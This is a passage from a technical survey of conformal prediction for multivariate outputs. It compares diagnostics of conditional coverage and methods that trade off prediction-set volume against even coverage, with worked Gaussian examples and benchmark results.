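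When marginal coverage is exactly on target, excesses and shortfalls in coverage cancel on average, so the two parts of the true L₁-ERT are equal. The split is then informative only for other versions, such as L₂.

*Conformal Prediction Assessment* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains a classifier to predict coverage, but uses its predictions directly. Its Conditional Validity Index is the average of |h(X) − (1−α)|, where h(X) is the predicted coverage at X. The index estimates the same quantity as L₁-ERT, but it counts noise in h as uneven coverage. If true coverage equals the 90% target everywhere and the predictions scatter around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the index is about 0.024, while L₁-ERT with held-out outcomes averages zero. The published formula also averages over the same examples that trained the classifier, so overfitting can raise the index further.

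Zhou and colleagues tested how well the index ranks nine interval methods in four simulated settings, where they could compute the true coverage deviation. They used 2,000 examples to build and assess the intervals. The average weighted rank correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.90, where 1 means perfect agreement. The index was less reliable at identifying the best three methods when several were nearly tied.

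### A test with eight features

Braun and colleagues compared the diagnostics on a simulated problem with eight features, each uniform between −1 and 1. The output is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 + |x₁| + x₁², so only the first feature matters. One method gives every input an interval of the same length, calibrated on 3,000 examples. The other uses the true 5% and 95% quantiles at each input, so its conditional coverage is exactly 90%. The comparison is also relevant to vector outputs, even though this output is a single number, because ERT, the coverage gap and WSC use only the inputs and the outcomes Z.

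The table gives the average results with 1,500 test examples. For the equal-length intervals, the true coverage deviation is 0.098.

| Diagnostic | Equal-length intervals | Ideal intervals | Value under perfectly even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT | 0.091 | −0.005 | 0 |
| L₂-ERT | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0 |
| Coverage gap over clusters | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Lowest coverage of any cluster | 0.868 | 0.881 | 0.9 |
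| WSC | 0.740 | 0.790 | 0.9 |

L₁-ERT recovers 93% of the true deviation and is within one standard error of zero for the ideal intervals. The coverage gap barely distinguishes the two methods, and both values are about what sampling noise alone would produce. Braun and colleagues set the number of clusters by the fourth root of the test size, which gives about six clusters of 250 examples here. With perfectly even coverage, the expected gap would be 0.015. Clustering is also unlikely to reveal the problem, because seven of the eight features are irrelevant. Even splitting the inputs at x₁ = 0 would not reveal it, since the noise is the same on both sides.

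WSC is lower for the uneven intervals, as it should be, but a reader who saw only the 0.790 for the ideal intervals would conclude that they fail badly somewhere. The bias was still present with 50,000 test examples. Size-stratified coverage, Pearson correlation and HSIC could not detect the failure, because the uneven intervals all have the same length. (The correlation is strictly undefined in this case, and the published table gives it as zero.)

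This problem suits a classifier based on decision trees, which can ignore irrelevant features. Braun and colleagues found that clusters also approximate p(x) well when there is only one feature. They then used eight features and two harder noise patterns, one of which was the ten narrow strips. LightGBM, a fast method that combines many decision trees, followed both patterns, but the clusters did not.

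### How much the classifier matters

The same team compared classifiers on eight real regression datasets. They used 40% of each dataset to fit a point predictor, 10% to calibrate equal-length intervals, and up to 50% to estimate ERT by five-fold cross-validation. The true ERT is unknown on real data, so they divided each estimate by the largest one any classifier achieved on that dataset at any test size. The table shows these ratios averaged over datasets and test sizes.

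| Classifier | L₁-ERT | L₂-ERT | KL-ERT | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv1.1 (pretrained neural network, on a GPU) | 72.7% | 54.0% | 59.2% | 16.0 |
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 70.3% | 49.0% | 54.1% | 20.2 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 68.9% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 2.4 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 67.3% | 36.9% | 35.1% | 4.4 |
| Clusters, as in the coverage gap | 33.7% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 0.2 |

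Even the best classifier averages only 73% because the average includes small test sets, which give it less to learn from. The percentages do not show how much of the true deviation each classifier detects, since the largest estimate may be too low or, by chance, too high. The ranking is still informative, and clusters detect less than half as much deviation as LightGBM on every version. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM as the default because it is nearly as good as the slower classifiers.

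A classifier that is too simple can miss coverage failures, though a more flexible one isn't always necessary. Zhou and colleagues found that logistic regression performed poorly in nonlinear settings, because it can represent only a steady rise or fall in coverage along each feature. In the eight-feature test, it would detect almost none of the variation in coverage, which is lowest at both ends of the first feature and highest in the middle.

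### What a low value leaves open

A clearly positive ERT is evidence that conditional coverage fails. A value near zero may mean that coverage is even, that the classifier is too weak, or that the test set is too small. Two methods with the same coverage deviation can have different ERT estimates. If one method fails for all night rides and the other for a complicated combination of place, time and weather, a classifier will find the first failure with far fewer examples.

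The versions of ERT can also disagree. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues report an L₁-ERT of 0.150 but a KL-ERT of −0.216 for one kind of label set. The true KL-ERT cannot be negative, so the classifier's probabilities must have scored worse than the constant under the logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. The classifier still often placed inputs on the correct side of the target.

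On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, one kind of label set had an L₁-ERT of 0.007 but a KL-ERT of 0.409. At least one of these estimates must be far from the truth, because for any target coverage between 50% and 95%, an average KL divergence of 0.409 implies a coverage deviation of at least 0.12. Braun and colleagues attribute the contrast to empty sets, whose zero coverage the KL version weights more heavily, but that cannot be the whole explanation.

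All these diagnostics also depend on which inputs the analyst collects. If the taxi data do not record whether a passenger has a suitcase, p(x) averages over passengers with and without one, and no classifier trained on these data can be used to check whether the sets cover both groups equally often.

### What an average hides

Even a perfect estimate of the coverage deviation leaves out how the errors are distributed. In the two-group example, let the noisy group with σ = 3 make up 10% of inputs instead of half. The sets with the smallest mean area still miss nine times as often in the noisy group, so at 90% marginal coverage the miss rates are 5.6% and 50%. Coverage is therefore 94.4% in the common group and 50% in the rare one. The coverage deviation is

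0.9 × 0.044 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.08,

exactly the same as for 98% and 82% in equal groups. Yet a person in the rare group receives a set that is wrong half the time. The table compares the true values of several diagnostics, without any estimation error.

| Diagnostic | Equal groups, 98% and 82% | Noisy group 10% of inputs, 94.4% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage deviation (L₁) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Mean squared deviation (L₂) | 0.006 | 0.018 |
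| KL-ERT | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| Correlation of size and coverage | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Worst slab with 20% of inputs, if a slab can isolate the noisy group | 82% | 72% |
| Coverage of the noisy group | 82% | 50% |

The L₂ version nearly triples because squaring gives more weight to large errors. Splitting it shows that under-coverage accounts for 90% of the total in the rare-group case but only half in the equal-group case. WSC with δ = 20% understates the failure because any slab that large must include at least as many people from the common group as from the rare one.

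ERT can also measure severe failures directly. Braun and colleagues prove that for any nonnegative convex function f of the coverage that is zero at the target level, some proper loss makes ERT equal to the average of f(p(X)). An analyst who considers coverage below 80% unacceptable could choose f(p) = max(0, 0.8 − p), the shortfall below 80%. The estimate sums 0.8 − Z over the test examples whose coverage the classifier predicts to be below 80%, and divides by the size of the test set. The true value is zero for the equal groups and 0.03 for the rare-group case.

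Zhou and colleagues plot the predicted coverages from lowest to highest to show the whole distribution. With perfect predictions, the curve for the equal groups would be at 82% for the first half of the inputs and at 98% for the rest. For the rare-group case, it would be at 50% for the first tenth and at 94.4% for the rest. With real predictions, noise spreads the curve out even when every input has the same coverage, so a low left end is convincing evidence of undercoverage only if held-out examples with low predicted coverage also have low observed coverage.

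## How multivariate methods choose between the two aims

A diagnostic can reveal uneven coverage, but the cause usually lies in the nonconformity score. Let Fₓ(q) be the probability that the true answer at input x has a score of at most q. If calibration gives the threshold q̂, the conditional coverage is

p(x) = Fₓ(q̂).

Every input gets the same threshold, so coverage varies across inputs when the value of Fₓ at that threshold does. Some methods allow this variation because it reduces average volume. Others use a score whose distribution is the same for every input, so that the sets grow in proportion to the noise.

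### Why a score with the same distribution everywhere gives even coverage

Suppose Fₓ is the same function F at every input. The calibration set determines q̂ without using the new example, so for any given calibration set the coverage at every input is F(q̂), which is also the marginal coverage. Its average over calibration sets is k/(n+1) if no scores tie. Dheur and colleagues state this result for an infinitely large calibration set, but the argument works for any size. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because nobody can construct a score with this property for every distribution without knowing the distribution.

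For coverage to be equal across inputs at a single target level 1−α, it is enough that the score's 1−α quantile is the same at every input.

The table applies this to the earlier example with two outputs and round Gaussian noise, with σ = 1 in one group and σ = 3 in the other. Here r is the distance from the answer to the centre of its distribution.

| Score | Fₓ(q) | Coverage, σ = 1 | Coverage, σ = 3 |
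|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 − exp(−q²/(2σ²)) | about 100% | 80% |
| Minus the density | 1 − 2πσ²t, with t = −q | 98% | 82% |
| r/σ | 1 − exp(−q²/2) | 90% | 90% |

Only the last distribution does not depend on σ. The distribution of a random score that ignores both x and y would not depend on σ either, but its prediction sets would be useless. Whether coverage is even across x therefore depends only on the distribution of the score, while volume depends on which values of y the score ranks first.

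### Methods that minimise average volume

DR-CP scores an answer y by −f̂(y | x), where f̂ is an estimated density, and returns the set {y : f̂(y | x) ≥ −q̂}. This takes one density evaluation per answer and no random samples. Because the threshold −q̂ is the same for every input, the model must get the absolute level of the densities right as well as their order. If the model overestimates the spread at some input by enough, its density there never reaches the threshold and the set is empty.

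Minimum-volume conformal sets (MVCS) avoid density estimation. Braun, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Volume Conformal Sets for Multivariate Regression*, choose a family of shapes and learn the member with the least volume. The sets are

C(x) = {y : ‖M(x)(y − f(x))‖ₚ ≤ q̂},

where f(x) is the point prediction, M(x) is a positive definite matrix that depends on the input, and ‖v‖ₚ is the p-norm (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). The value p = 2 gives ellipsoids, and as p grows the shape approaches a box, or a sheared box if M(x) is not diagonal. For p below 1 the expression is no longer a true norm, and the shape is a star with inward-curving sides.

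The method learns p, f and an unscaled matrix Λ(x) together by minimising

log Σᵢ 1/det Λ(xᵢ) + d log σᵣ + log λₚ.

The sum runs over the training examples, σᵣ is the r-th largest of their scores ‖Λ(xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))‖ₚ, and λₚ = 2ᵈ Γ(1+1/p)ᵈ / Γ(1+d/p) is the volume of the unit ball of the p-norm. With rank r, at least a share 1−α of the examples lie inside their sets. Multiplying Λ by a constant lowers the first term as much as it raises the second, so the overall scale of Λ cancels. The expression equals the logarithm of the total volume of the sets after a common factor has made them just large enough to contain the required share of training answers.

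This constraint is marginal, so the learned sizes are not proportional to the noise. In the two-group example, the noise differs by a factor of three, but the radii that minimise mean area differ only by a factor of two, which gives 98% coverage in the less noisy group and 82% in the noisier one. Discs with radii in a three-to-one ratio would give 90% in both groups. Whether a method with adaptive ellipsoids favours small volume or even coverage therefore depends on how it fits the matrix.

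Braun and colleagues use neural networks for f and Λ. They first train f on squared error, then train Λ with f held fixed, and finally train both together. This order matters because if f overfits, its training errors are too small to fit Λ well. They also let p differ between up to 2ᵈ parts of the output space, which allows asymmetric shapes, but this often overfitted in regression with an input-dependent matrix. Like an ellipse, a single p-norm ball cannot split into separate regions around two likely destinations.

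The optimisation can also stop at a local minimum. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) shows that part of the difficulty is inherent, using the simpler problem of one distribution without inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm that returns a ball can guarantee, for every distribution, a radius within a factor 1 + 1/dᵉ of the smallest possible, for any constant e > 0. The paper's own algorithm instead returns an ellipsoid whose root volume is guaranteed to be within a factor of roughly 1 + 1/√d of that of the best ball with slightly higher coverage. These are worst-case results, and gradient descent may do much better on ordinary data.

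### Replacing a score with its conditional rank

Any score s can be converted into one that gives even coverage. Dheur and colleagues replace it with its conditional rank,

s′(x, y) = P(s(x, Y) ≤ s(x, y) | X = x),

the probability that the true answer at x has a score no larger than that of y. If the original score has a continuous distribution at x, the new one is uniform between 0 and 1. A value of at most u means that the original score is at or below its own u-quantile, which happens with probability u. The distribution is therefore the same at every input.

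The conversion keeps the order of answers at each input and changes only where the set stops. In the two-group example, the plain distance and the negated density both become 1 − exp(−r²/(2σ²)), so both give the discs with even coverage.

The C-HDR score is the conditional rank of minus the density, which is the probability, under the base model, of all answers whose density is at least that of y. Its prediction sets are the model's highest density regions.

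The rank rarely has a formula, so the method usually draws K random answers from the model and uses the share whose original score is no larger than y's. Dheur and colleagues prove that coverage is even for an exact model as K goes to infinity. If coverage is also averaged over the random draws, it is even for any K, because an exact model draws from the same distribution as the true answer, which is therefore equally likely to take any of the K+1 ranks.

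At a 90% target, the method still needs at least nine draws (K ≥ 9), the same as the minimum number of calibration examples. With only five, the largest set short of the whole space has 5/6 coverage, so the method returns the whole space. Dheur and colleagues found that sets tended to become smaller and coverage more even as K increased.

Even 100 draws can be too few if the model is overconfident. Suppose there are two outputs with round Gaussian noise, and the model's standard deviation is half the true value at every input. About 29% of true answers then have lower density under the model than all 100 draws and receive the highest possible score, 1. The 90% threshold is therefore 1, and the set is again the whole space. With an exact formula for the rank, calibration would set the threshold to 0.9999 and give the correct discs.

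### Unions of balls around random samples

Many generative models can produce samples but cannot evaluate a density. Probabilistic conformal prediction (PCP), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs only the samples. It draws L answers Ỹ₁, …, Ỹ_L from the model at x and uses the distance to the nearest one as the score,

s(x, y) = minₗ ‖y − Ỹₗ‖.

The set is a union of L balls of radius q̂. At noisy inputs the samples lie further apart and the balls overlap less, so the set grows with the noise, but only up to a limit. L balls of volume V can never fill more than LV, while the volume needed for 90% coverage has no upper limit. For two outputs and round Gaussian noise, even the best possible set with the total area of the L discs has a coverage of only

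1 − exp(−L q̂²/(2σ²)).

With 100 discs of radius 0.3, this limit is 98.9% for σ = 1, 39% for σ = 3 and 4% for σ = 10, even with a perfect base model.

A union of random balls also wastes volume. An answer is in the set if at least one sample lands near it, so as the density falls, the chance of inclusion declines gradually instead of dropping to zero at a threshold. In the two-group example with an exact model and a very large L, PCP has coverage of about 98% and 82%, the same as the global density threshold, but its mean area is 79, compared with 61 for the threshold and 72 for even-coverage discs. Increasing L further does not eliminate the excess area, because calibration then shrinks the balls.

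C-PCP replaces the PCP score with its conditional rank. It draws K further answers at each input to estimate how far a typical answer lies from its nearest sample, so noisy inputs get larger balls. With an exact model, this makes coverage equal across inputs, but the sets still waste volume. In the example, their mean area with very many balls is 90.5, 25% more than for C-HDR. Dheur and colleagues add that unions of balls do badly with many outputs, because samples are sparse and the balls must be large to reach the answers between them.

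Plassier and colleagues proposed a related method, CP²-PCP, in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* (2024). One version of its score is

s(x, y) = minₗ ‖y − Ỹₗ‖ / τ̂(x),

where τ̂(x) is the 1−α quantile of the PCP score among K model draws at x. The division aligns one quantile of the score between inputs, while the conditional rank aligns the whole distribution. Dheur and colleagues prove that the two approaches give the same sets when the model is exact and the numbers of calibration examples and draws are unlimited.

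The methods behave differently when the model is wrong. A ratio has no upper limit, so a method that uses one can extend a set beyond all of the model's draws. In the overconfident example, if the plain distance is divided in the same way, calibration doubles the radius at every input and the sets are correct. But if the calibrated threshold is not close to 1, equal coverage across inputs also requires the score distributions at different inputs to have the same shape.

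Both CP²-PCP and C-PCP take their adjustment from the base model, so errors in that model affect the adjustment. *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* (2025), from the same group as CP²-PCP, estimates the conditional quantile from observed scores instead. The analyst sets aside some data, computes the score of each true answer, and trains a regression model to predict the 1−α quantile of the score from the input. The rectified score is, for example, the original score divided by this prediction. The method works with any original score and can correct a base model that is overconfident at some inputs and underconfident at others, provided the regression captures that pattern.

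### Rescaled errors and latent balls

Standardised residuals use the score

s(x, y) = ‖Σ̂(x)^(−1/2) (y − f(x))‖,

where Σ̂(x) is an estimate of the error covariance at x. The sets are ellipsoids whose size and orientation follow the local noise. Braun, Berta and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Standardized Residuals for Conformal Prediction*, learn the covariance as a function of the input, and Meyer and Xu credit this with better conditional coverage. A simpler version computes the covariance from the errors at the nearest training inputs.

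Coverage is the same at every input if the distribution of the standardised error's length doesn't depend on the input. Gaussian errors satisfy this even when their covariance varies, and the ellipsoids are then also the smallest sets. For the passenger with two equally likely destinations 20 km apart, the ellipse with 90% coverage has an area of about 117 km², whereas two discs with the same coverage would have a total area of 29 km².

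L-CP can bend the sets as well as stretch them. It requires an invertible generative model, such as a normalising flow, which turns a standard Gaussian vector z into an answer y = Q̂(z; x). The score is the length of the vector that produces y,

s(x, y) = ‖Q̂⁻¹(y; x)‖.

The prediction set is the image of a ball of radius q̂ in latent space. If the model is exact, the latent vector of the true answer is standard Gaussian at every input, so its length has the same distribution at every input, and so coverage is the same too. The method needs one inversion per answer, while C-HDR and C-PCP need many samples; Dheur and colleagues used 100 for C-HDR and 200 for C-PCP.

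L-CP does not minimise volume, because a ball around z = 0 may not contain the densest answers. With one output, it returns the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles. For exponential noise with mean 1, this interval has length 2.94, while the interval from 0 to the 90% quantile has the same coverage and length 2.30. A continuous map also turns a ball into a connected set, so the region for the suitcase passenger must include a corridor between home and the airport.

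M-CP is a box method that widens its sets by addition instead of multiplication. It estimates a lower quantile lᵢ(x) and an upper quantile uᵢ(x) for each output and uses the score

s(x, y) = maxᵢ max{lᵢ(x) − yᵢ, yᵢ − uᵢ(x)}.

The set is a box that extends q̂ beyond the estimated quantiles on every side. Dheur and colleagues show that coverage is the same for every input if the quantiles are exact, the outputs are independent given the input, and each interval has coverage (1−α)^(1/d), because then q̂ = 0 in large samples. Their experiments instead use intervals with coverage 1−α for each output. In the two-group example, such boxes contain only 81% of answers, so calibration adds 0.49 to every side. This addition is larger relative to the spread when σ = 1 than when σ = 3, so coverage is 93.6% in the first group and 86.4% in the second.

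### Minimising volume under a conditional constraint

The methods with even coverage described so far take their shapes from the base model or from a fixed family. Super-level-set regression (SLS) instead learns the smallest sets directly while it aims for 1−α coverage at each input. In *Super-Level-Set Regression*, Braun and colleagues write the sets as {y : G(x, y) ≤ q(x)} and pose the problem

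minimise E[Vol_G(q(X), X)] subject to q(x) ≥ the 1−α quantile of G(x, Y) at every x,

where Vol_G(q, x) is the volume of the set at x when the threshold is q. If G can represent any shape, the solution is the highest density region at every input.

Training on this problem directly fails. The true answers appear only in the constraint, so if q is fixed while G changes, the volume collapses to zero. The remedy uses examples whose score is already close to the boundary. For them G(X, Y) is approximately q(X), so the volume at G(X, Y) can stand in for the volume at q(X). Braun and colleagues therefore minimise

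E[ 1{Y is in the window} × Vol_G(G(X, Y), X) ] / (φ + ψ),

where the window contains the answers whose score lies between the 1−α−φ and 1−α+ψ quantiles at their input. This expression equals the average volume over all coverage levels in that range. As φ and ψ shrink to zero, it converges to the volume at the target level, under regularity conditions on G.

The quantiles depend on G and are unknown, so training alternates between the two:

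1. In a warm-up phase, minimise Vol_G(G(X, Y), X) over all examples, which amounts to averaging over every coverage level.
2. With the quantile estimates fixed, adjust G to reduce the volume for the examples in the window.
3. With G fixed, update the estimates of the three quantiles (target, lower and upper) by minimising the pinball loss, whose minimiser is the conditional quantile.
4. Narrow the window and return to step 2.

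The window matters when the best shape depends on the coverage level. In an example with one output, exponential noise and a 30% coverage target, the sets must be intervals around a learned centre. The warm-up puts the centre at the median, where the interval needs length 0.59 to reach 30% coverage. The shortest interval with that coverage starts at zero and has length 0.36, and the later steps move the centre towards its midpoint. In practice the window keeps a small positive width, because a zero-width window would contain no examples and make training sensitive to small errors in the quantiles.

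The method takes G to be the squared length of a rescaled error after a volume-preserving normalising flow. The flow can bend an ellipsoid into any smooth region that can be deformed into a ball, and the volume still has a simple formula. A union of several such regions can represent separate destinations. Training then minimises the sum of their volumes, which is larger than the volume of the union when the regions overlap.

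The constraint applies at each input separately, so minimising the average volume gives the same ideal sets as minimising the average log volume. Braun and colleagues recommend log volume when there are many outputs. Under a marginal constraint, the choice between the two objectives would change how coverage is distributed, as the geometric means in the two-group example showed.

Optimal transport offers another way to combine the aims. Like Thurin and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues map the errors onto a ball and use the distance from its centre as the score. Moving an error s to a point u has transport cost (s−u)ᵀM(s−u), and they look for the map with the lowest total cost. Different matrices M give different maps, whose sets have the same coverage but different volumes, so they search for the M that gives the smallest volume. The basic version fits a single map to all the errors, so its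 sets have the same size for every input, and coverage is even across inputs only if the distribution of the scores does not depend on the input.

The individualised version learns a separate map and matrix for each input. If the local map is exact, the score has the same distribution at every input, so coverage is even. Fitting a map for every input would take too long, so the method fits them at a few anchor points and gives each input the map of its nearest anchor. Inputs with the same anchor get the same region, shifted to their own predictions. In simulations with 3 to 20 anchors, Zhang and colleagues found that more anchors substantially improved local coverage. At each number of anchors, learning M gave smaller sets than the ordinary squared distance, with comparable local coverage. The sets were therefore probably smaller because they had better shapes, not because coverage moved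 between inputs.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that coverage at a given input converges to 1−α if the learned score converges to the ideal one at that input. That assumption generally fails with a fixed number of anchors. Finding the nearest anchor also becomes less meaningful with many input variables, and for real data they reduced the inputs to at most eight components.

Kiyani and colleagues train prediction sets of the form {y : s(x, y) ≤ h(x)}, where h is a learned threshold function, to meet their coverage constraints, which lie between marginal and conditional coverage. Training adjusts two functions in opposition: h to reduce average length, and f, from a class the analyst chose, to increase the penalty for any coverage error that f can detect.

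In this example, four kinds of taxi trip are equally common. Two are by day, with σ = 1 and 1.5, and two are by night, with σ = 2 and 3. There are again two outputs and a 90% target. The table shows the smallest sets under three choices of the class.

| Coverage must be 90% | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | Mean area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 97.5% | 94.5% | 90.2% | 77.8% | 51.9 |
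| By day and by night | 93.8% | 86.2% | 93.8% | 86.2% | 56.8 |
| For every kind of trip | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 58.8 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the method for single-output intervals. The optimality argument also holds for several outputs, since it uses only densities and volumes. Training is harder with several outputs because it needs the volume of {y : s(x, y) ≤ h(x)} at every input and the rate at which that volume changes with h(x). Both have formulas for ellipsoids, but a general score requires repeated Monte Carlo estimates, which become less reliable as outputs are added.

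### What one final threshold cannot repair

All these results about even coverage assume an exact base model or conditional quantile. Real models have errors, and the final calibration corrects them only on average.

Suppose the base model in the two-group example understates the difference in noise and estimates standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.5, when the true values are 1 and 3. Before calibration, C-HDR's nominal 90% sets cover 99.4% of the easy group and 79.8% of the noisy group. The average is 89.6%, so calibration enlarges every radius by only about 1%, which raises coverage to 99.5% and 80.5%. More calibration data would make this adjustment more precise but wouldn't close the gap between the groups.

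The table compares C-HDR and DR-CP under this error and under the opposite one, where the model exaggerates the noise in the second group.

| Estimated σ (true values 1 and 3) | Method | Coverage, σ = 1 | Coverage, σ = 3 | Mean area | Coverage deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | C-HDR | 90% | 90% | 72.3 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | DR-CP | 98% | 82% | 60.8 | 8 |
| 1.5 and 2.5 | C-HDR | 99.5% | 80.5% | 62.9 | 9.5 |
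| 1.5 and 2.5 | DR-CP | 99.9% | 80.1% | 69.2 | 9.9 |
| 1 and 4 | C-HDR | 83.9% | 96.1% | 97.5 | 6.1 |
| 1 and 4 | DR-CP | 97.6% | 82.4% | 60.8 | 7.6 |

With the exact model, both methods are on the size–coverage frontier, one at each end. With estimates of 1.5 and 2.5, both are off it, since the true volume minimum has a smaller mean area and a smaller deviation than either. DR-CP has larger sets than C-HDR here, although it aims for small volume. With estimates of 1 and 4, C-HDR overcovers the noisy group, where extra coverage adds the most area, and its mean area is 35% above that of even coverage. DR-CP happens to stay almost exactly on the frontier. A method's name and theoretical aim therefore don't determine where it ends up on real data.

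The model's accuracy does limit how uneven C-HDR's coverage can be. Let D(x) be the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions at x, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of answers. If the method computes ranks exactly, the model assigns probability q̂ to the prediction set at every input, so the true coverage p(x) is within D(x) of q̂. With a large calibration set, the average of p(x) is 1−α, so q̂ is within E[D(X)] of 1−α. The coverage deviation is therefore at most 2E[D(X)]. This bound can be very loose. For estimates of 1.5 and 2.5, the average distance is 0.21, so the bound is 42 percentage points, while the actual deviation is 9.5.

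For CP²-PCP, *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction with Approximate Conditional Validity* bounds the share of inputs with too much coverage:

P( p(X) > 1−α+ρ ) ≤ (E[D(X)] + a calibration remainder) / ρ.

With a 90% target, if the average distance is 0.01 and the remainder is negligible, at most 20% of inputs have coverage above 95%. An analyst cannot compute the average distance directly from real data, because D(x) depends on the unknown true distribution.

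Rectification can repair some of these errors. With σ estimates of 1.5 and 2.5, the 90% quantile of the distance divided by the estimated σ is 1.43 in the easy group and 2.58 in the noisy one. A regression on enough observed scores can learn these two values, and dividing the scores by them restores 90% coverage in both groups. But rectification changes only the size of the set at each input. If the model ranks the answers wrongly, the set still has the wrong shape and is larger than necessary. The regression also has its own errors, and the examples it uses can't also be used to train the base model or for the final calibration.

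Super-level-set regression has the same limitation. Its final score is G(x, y)/q(x), where q(x) is the learned quantile, and calibration multiplies every q(x) by the same factor. If q(x) is too small for night rides and too large for day rides, that factor restores average coverage but leaves both errors in place. Braun and colleagues suggest that analysts can skip calibration when the learned quantile is accurate enough, but the sets then also lose their marginal coverage guarantee.

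## Judging methods on both measures together

Four recent studies have measured both the size of prediction sets and how uneven their coverage is on real data with several outputs. All four contain examples of the trade-off, but also many cases where one method has smaller sets and more even coverage than another.

### Four comparisons on real data

| Study | Methods | Multi-output datasets | Outputs | Runs | Measure of uneven coverage | Measure of size |
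|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dheur and colleagues | 9 | 13 | 2 to 16 | 10 | WSC, CEC-X, CEC-V | Median and mean volume |
| Braun and colleagues, ERT benchmark | 13 | 6 | 2 or 8 | 10 | L₁-ERT, L₂-ERT, WSC | Root volume |
| Braun and colleagues, super-level-set regression | 6 | 6 | 2 or 8 | 10 | L₁-ERT | Root volume |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 5 | 2 to 16 | 100 | Root mean squared coverage error | Median root volume |

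Dheur and colleagues gave all nine methods the same base model, a normalising flow, so differences between methods come from the score. They then repeated the comparison with a random forest and a Gaussian mixture. The datasets have 7,207 to 50,000 examples and up to 279 input variables. On most datasets, C-PCP, L-CP and C-HDR had the most even coverage, as their theory predicts. DR-CP and PCP were among the least even, and box methods were in between.

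DR-CP consistently had the smallest mean volume but uneven coverage, which is the expected trade-off. PCP did not follow this trade-off, because it tended to have both the largest sets and uneven coverage. Among the three methods with the most even coverage, C-HDR had the smallest median volume, but the differences were not statistically significant. These three differed more clearly in computing time, because methods that draw samples for every input, such as C-HDR and C-PCP, typically took 100 to 200 times as long as those that don't, such as L-CP.

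The same team reached similar conclusions when it tried the methods on small colour images, where the output is 3,072 pixel values and the only input is one of ten class labels. With so few distinct inputs, an analyst can measure conditional coverage directly for each class.

The ERT benchmark uses 60% of each dataset for training, 10% for calibration and 30% for testing. Braun and colleagues chose the large test share to measure conditional coverage precisely, and acknowledge that it may disadvantage methods that need more training data. The six datasets with several outputs are bias (air temperatures), casp (protein structure), house (house sales), rf1 and rf2 (river flow) and taxi. The methods do not all use the same base model. For example, MVCS learns its own centre and matrix by minimising volume, while C-HDR starts from an estimated density. The benchmark compares complete procedures,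 so a method can do badly because of its base model.

The experiment on super-level-set regression (SLS) uses the same six datasets and, according to the paper, was not intended as a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same linear predictor. Their study is the only one of these with a table of marginal coverage for every method and dataset.

### Where the trade-off appears

The taxi results in the ERT benchmark clearly show the trade-off that Braun and colleagues called fundamental. L-CP had a coverage deviation of 0.6 percentage points and a root volume of 3.13. The plain squared-error method, which gives every trip a disc of the same size, had a deviation of 2.7 points and a root volume of 1.89. L-CP's coverage was much more even, but its sets were 66% larger in root volume.

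Even here, making coverage even probably does not account for the whole difference in size. With an exact density, DR-CP's sets would have a mean area no larger than that of the identical discs. Their mean root area would also be no larger, because the mean root area equals the root of the mean area when all sets are the same size and is lower when sizes vary. Yet DR-CP's root volume on taxi was 2.26, almost two standard errors above 1.89. The estimated density was therefore probably inaccurate enough to enlarge the sets, and L-CP depends on a model of the same distribution.

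On house, some methods do better than others on both measures, so choosing between them involves no trade-off. Standardised residuals did better than MVCS on both, with a deviation of 5.3 points against 9.9 and a root volume of 1.01 against 1.28. Both differences are far larger than the variation between runs.

Across the thirteen methods, the rank correlation between set size and deviation lies between −0.15 and 0.21 on each of the six datasets. It would be strongly negative if the trade-off held across all the methods, because larger sets would go with smaller deviations. The value of 0.21 on taxi is mainly due to four methods whose deviation varied greatly between runs. Without them, the correlation on taxi is −0.57.

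A better test is to compare DR-CP and C-HDR, which differ only in whether the density threshold varies with the input.

| Dataset | DR-CP root volume | C-HDR root volume | DR-CP deviation (points) | C-HDR deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bias | 1.39 | 1.58 | 4.51 | 4.58 |
| casp | 1.21 | 1.11 | 4.65 | 4.42 |
| house | 1.04 | 1.15 | 6.43 | 4.95 |
| rf1 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 10.52 | 7.85 |
| rf2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 9.21 | 7.68 |
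| taxi | 2.26 | 2.56 | 1.51 | 1.42 |

C-HDR had larger sets on five of the six datasets and more even coverage on five. On rf1, its root volume was 5% larger, but with eight outputs that means about 50% more volume. The exception on size was casp, where C-HDR's results varied so much between runs that the order is uncertain. On bias, the published spread for C-HDR is undefined, which suggests that only one run produced a result. The trade-off is therefore visible when the comparison isolates it, though on taxi and bias the gain in evenness is too small to distinguish from noise.

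Replacing a score with its conditional rank can also improve both measures. On rf1, going from PCP to C-PCP reduced the deviation from 12.1 to 6.6 points and the root volume from 0.41 to 0.39. This is consistent with the theory because PCP is not on the size–coverage frontier.

Zhang and colleagues also found both patterns. Their individualised optimal transport method had smaller sets and a smaller coverage error than the standard conformal baseline on all five datasets. On taxi, it cut root volume by 22% and reduced the root mean squared coverage error from 3.3 to 2.9 points. But another method, which gives nearby calibration examples more weight, had more even coverage on three of the datasets, with considerably larger sets. On the dataset with 16 outputs, that method's error was 5.4 points, compared with 6.5 for the optimal transport method, and its median root volume was 2.88, compared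 with 1.76. A set with the larger of those root volumes has about 2,600 times the volume of a set with the smaller.

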